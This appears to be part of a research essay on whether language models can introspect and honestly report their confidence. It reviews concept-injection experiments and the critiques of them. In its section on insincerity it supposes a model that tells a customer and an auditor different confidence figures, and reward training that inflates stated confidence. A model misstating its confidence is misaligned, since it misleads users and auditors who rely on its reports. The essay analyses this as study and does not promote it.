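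The evidence on other kinds of self-knowledge is mixed, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) studied 21 open models and found that a model's judgements about grammar and likely words matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. In *Looking Inward* (2024), by contrast, researchers fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same information could. Ashuach and colleagues found a small private advantage for facts and none for mathematics.

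Honesty doesn't seem to require privileged access. A person who reads a thermometer and says "I have a fever" is being honest, and so is a model that reads 50 of its own samples and summarizes them. With privileged access, the report would take less computation and be harder to replace, since users could learn about the spread without drawing the samples. An honest report does need grounding, because an ungrounded statement can agree with the model's state only by coincidence or because the state rarely changes.

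### Injected concepts and what models detect

Lindsey tested grounding by changing a model's hidden states directly. In one example, Lindsey subtracted the hidden states for ordinary text from those for text in capital letters, which gives a pattern that represents capitals. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's hidden states and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 answered yes and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 runs without an injection, none of the standard models claimed to notice one.

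In another experiment, the researcher put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model about it. The model described the word as an accident. When the researcher also added the pattern for "bread" to the hidden states from before the reply, the model described the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, although the second answer was false because the researcher had tampered with that state.

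Later work supports a narrower reading of these results. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that every injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a model might detect only that something is odd. They added trials that used an unusual prompt to push the model towards a concept, without directly altering its hidden states. Four open-weight models often reported an injection on these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, similarly found that large open models could detect that something was wrong without reliably identifying the injected concept.

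If this pattern holds for uncertainty, a model might be able to report that it is unsure well before it can report which answers it is choosing between. That would fit Kirchhof and colleagues' finding that models cannot list their own possible answers in the right proportions without seeing samples.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own hidden states. In one, the label showed whether the model was influenced more by a fact it had learned or by a contradictory claim in the prompt. Llama 3 70B chose correctly among three labels 46% of the time for the learned fact. A simple classifier that saw only two of the names, with no access to the model's later layers, was right 50% of the time. Any claim that a model reports its own spread needs the same control, because an outsider could also guess from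 the question alone that a model would be uncertain about an obscure treaty.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another concern, causal bypassing, in which an intervention may produce an accurate report without acting through the internal state being reported. For instance, a steering direction that makes confident words more likely would raise a model's stated confidence without changing its judgement of the answer. Researchers could check for this by testing whether the direction also changes behaviour that doesn't involve those words, such as declining to answer.

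In a summary of the same work, Macar reports that base models cannot detect injections and that the ability emerges during later training, through methods that teach a model to prefer one response to another. DPO is one such method, and in the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, the version of Mistral that had become miscalibrated was the one trained with DPO. The models and tasks differ, so the link is tentative, but the training that helps a model report its internal states may also make its spread a worse guide to the truth.

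The best evidence that stated confidence is grounded comes from work by Kumaran and colleagues on Gemma, where swapping the hidden state stored just after an answer changed the confidence rating. The rating is therefore grounded in the model's evaluation of its answer, but nobody has shown that it is grounded in the spread. To test that, researchers would have to change how widely a model's answers vary while keeping the question and the finished answer the same, and see whether the rating changes too.

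### Lack of access and insincerity

A model whose stated confidence doesn't match its internal state isn't necessarily lying, because lying requires a speaker to judge one thing and say another. People also give false accounts of themselves without lying. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed in 1977, participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that demonstrably hadn't caused them. They had no access to the real causes, so they gave plausible ones instead.

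The results from Kirchhof and colleagues suggest that language models lack access to their own distribution over possible answers. The models they tested could describe the distribution once they saw samples from it, and there is no sign that they had been avoiding describing it before.

Suppose a model states 95% confidence when a customer asks and 60% when an auditor asks about the same finished answer. If the evaluation stored after the answer is the same in both cases, at least one of the figures misrepresents it, which would be insincere. If the evaluation itself has changed, the model is suggestible but may be reporting sincerely each time. For a fair comparison, the prompt should mention the audience only after the answer, since earlier text could also alter the evaluation.

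The same comparison could show what reward training does when it makes models sound more confident. If training raises both the internal evaluation and the stated figure, the model has become overconfident, but the figure still reflects that evaluation. If training raises only the figure, the developer has trained the model to state more confidence than its internal evaluation supports. Calling the second case a lie would go beyond the evidence unless the model also represents the figure as false. Users would still be misled, though, and the developer would be responsible.

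Conflicting behaviour alone doesn't show which case applies. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, small Qwen models often stated at least 90% confidence and then chose to pass. They may have overstated a lower estimate, or they may have had no single estimate behind both the stated confidence and the choice to pass.

### What developers have asked for

Developers have written that they want models to be both accurate and faithful. Keeling and Street quote a 2021 paper in which Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic say that a model "should give accurate information" and be "honest about itself and its internal state". Askell and colleagues add that it is not enough for a model to imitate the answers of a humble and honest expert. Kadavath and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wanted models to evaluate their confidence accurately and faithfully.

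Applied to the cases above, these aims often pull apart:

| What the model says | Matches its spread? | Matches its record? |
|---|---|---|
| "95%" for each of three different years | No | No |
| "90%" when 90% of samples agree and 60% of the answers are right | Yes | No |
| "60%" for the same answers, after an outside correction | No | Yes |
| "70%" by rote after every treaty date, when 70% are right | Only by chance | Yes, on average |
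| Both figures, each with its meaning | Yes | Yes |

The outside correction meets the demand for accurate information but doesn't describe the model's internal state. If the model has absorbed the correction, so that it also declines, looks things up and rates the alternatives accordingly, then 60% describes an internal state other than the spread. The warning about imitation rules out the rote 70%, unless the model presents it as its average on treaty dates, which would be true.

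When a model gives only one number, the wording should determine whether that number should mainly match the model's accuracy or its spread over possible answers. Most users will take "I'm 90% sure" as a claim about the answer, so the 90% should match how often answers given with that confidence are right. To report the spread, the model should use different words, such as "I'd give this answer nine times in ten".
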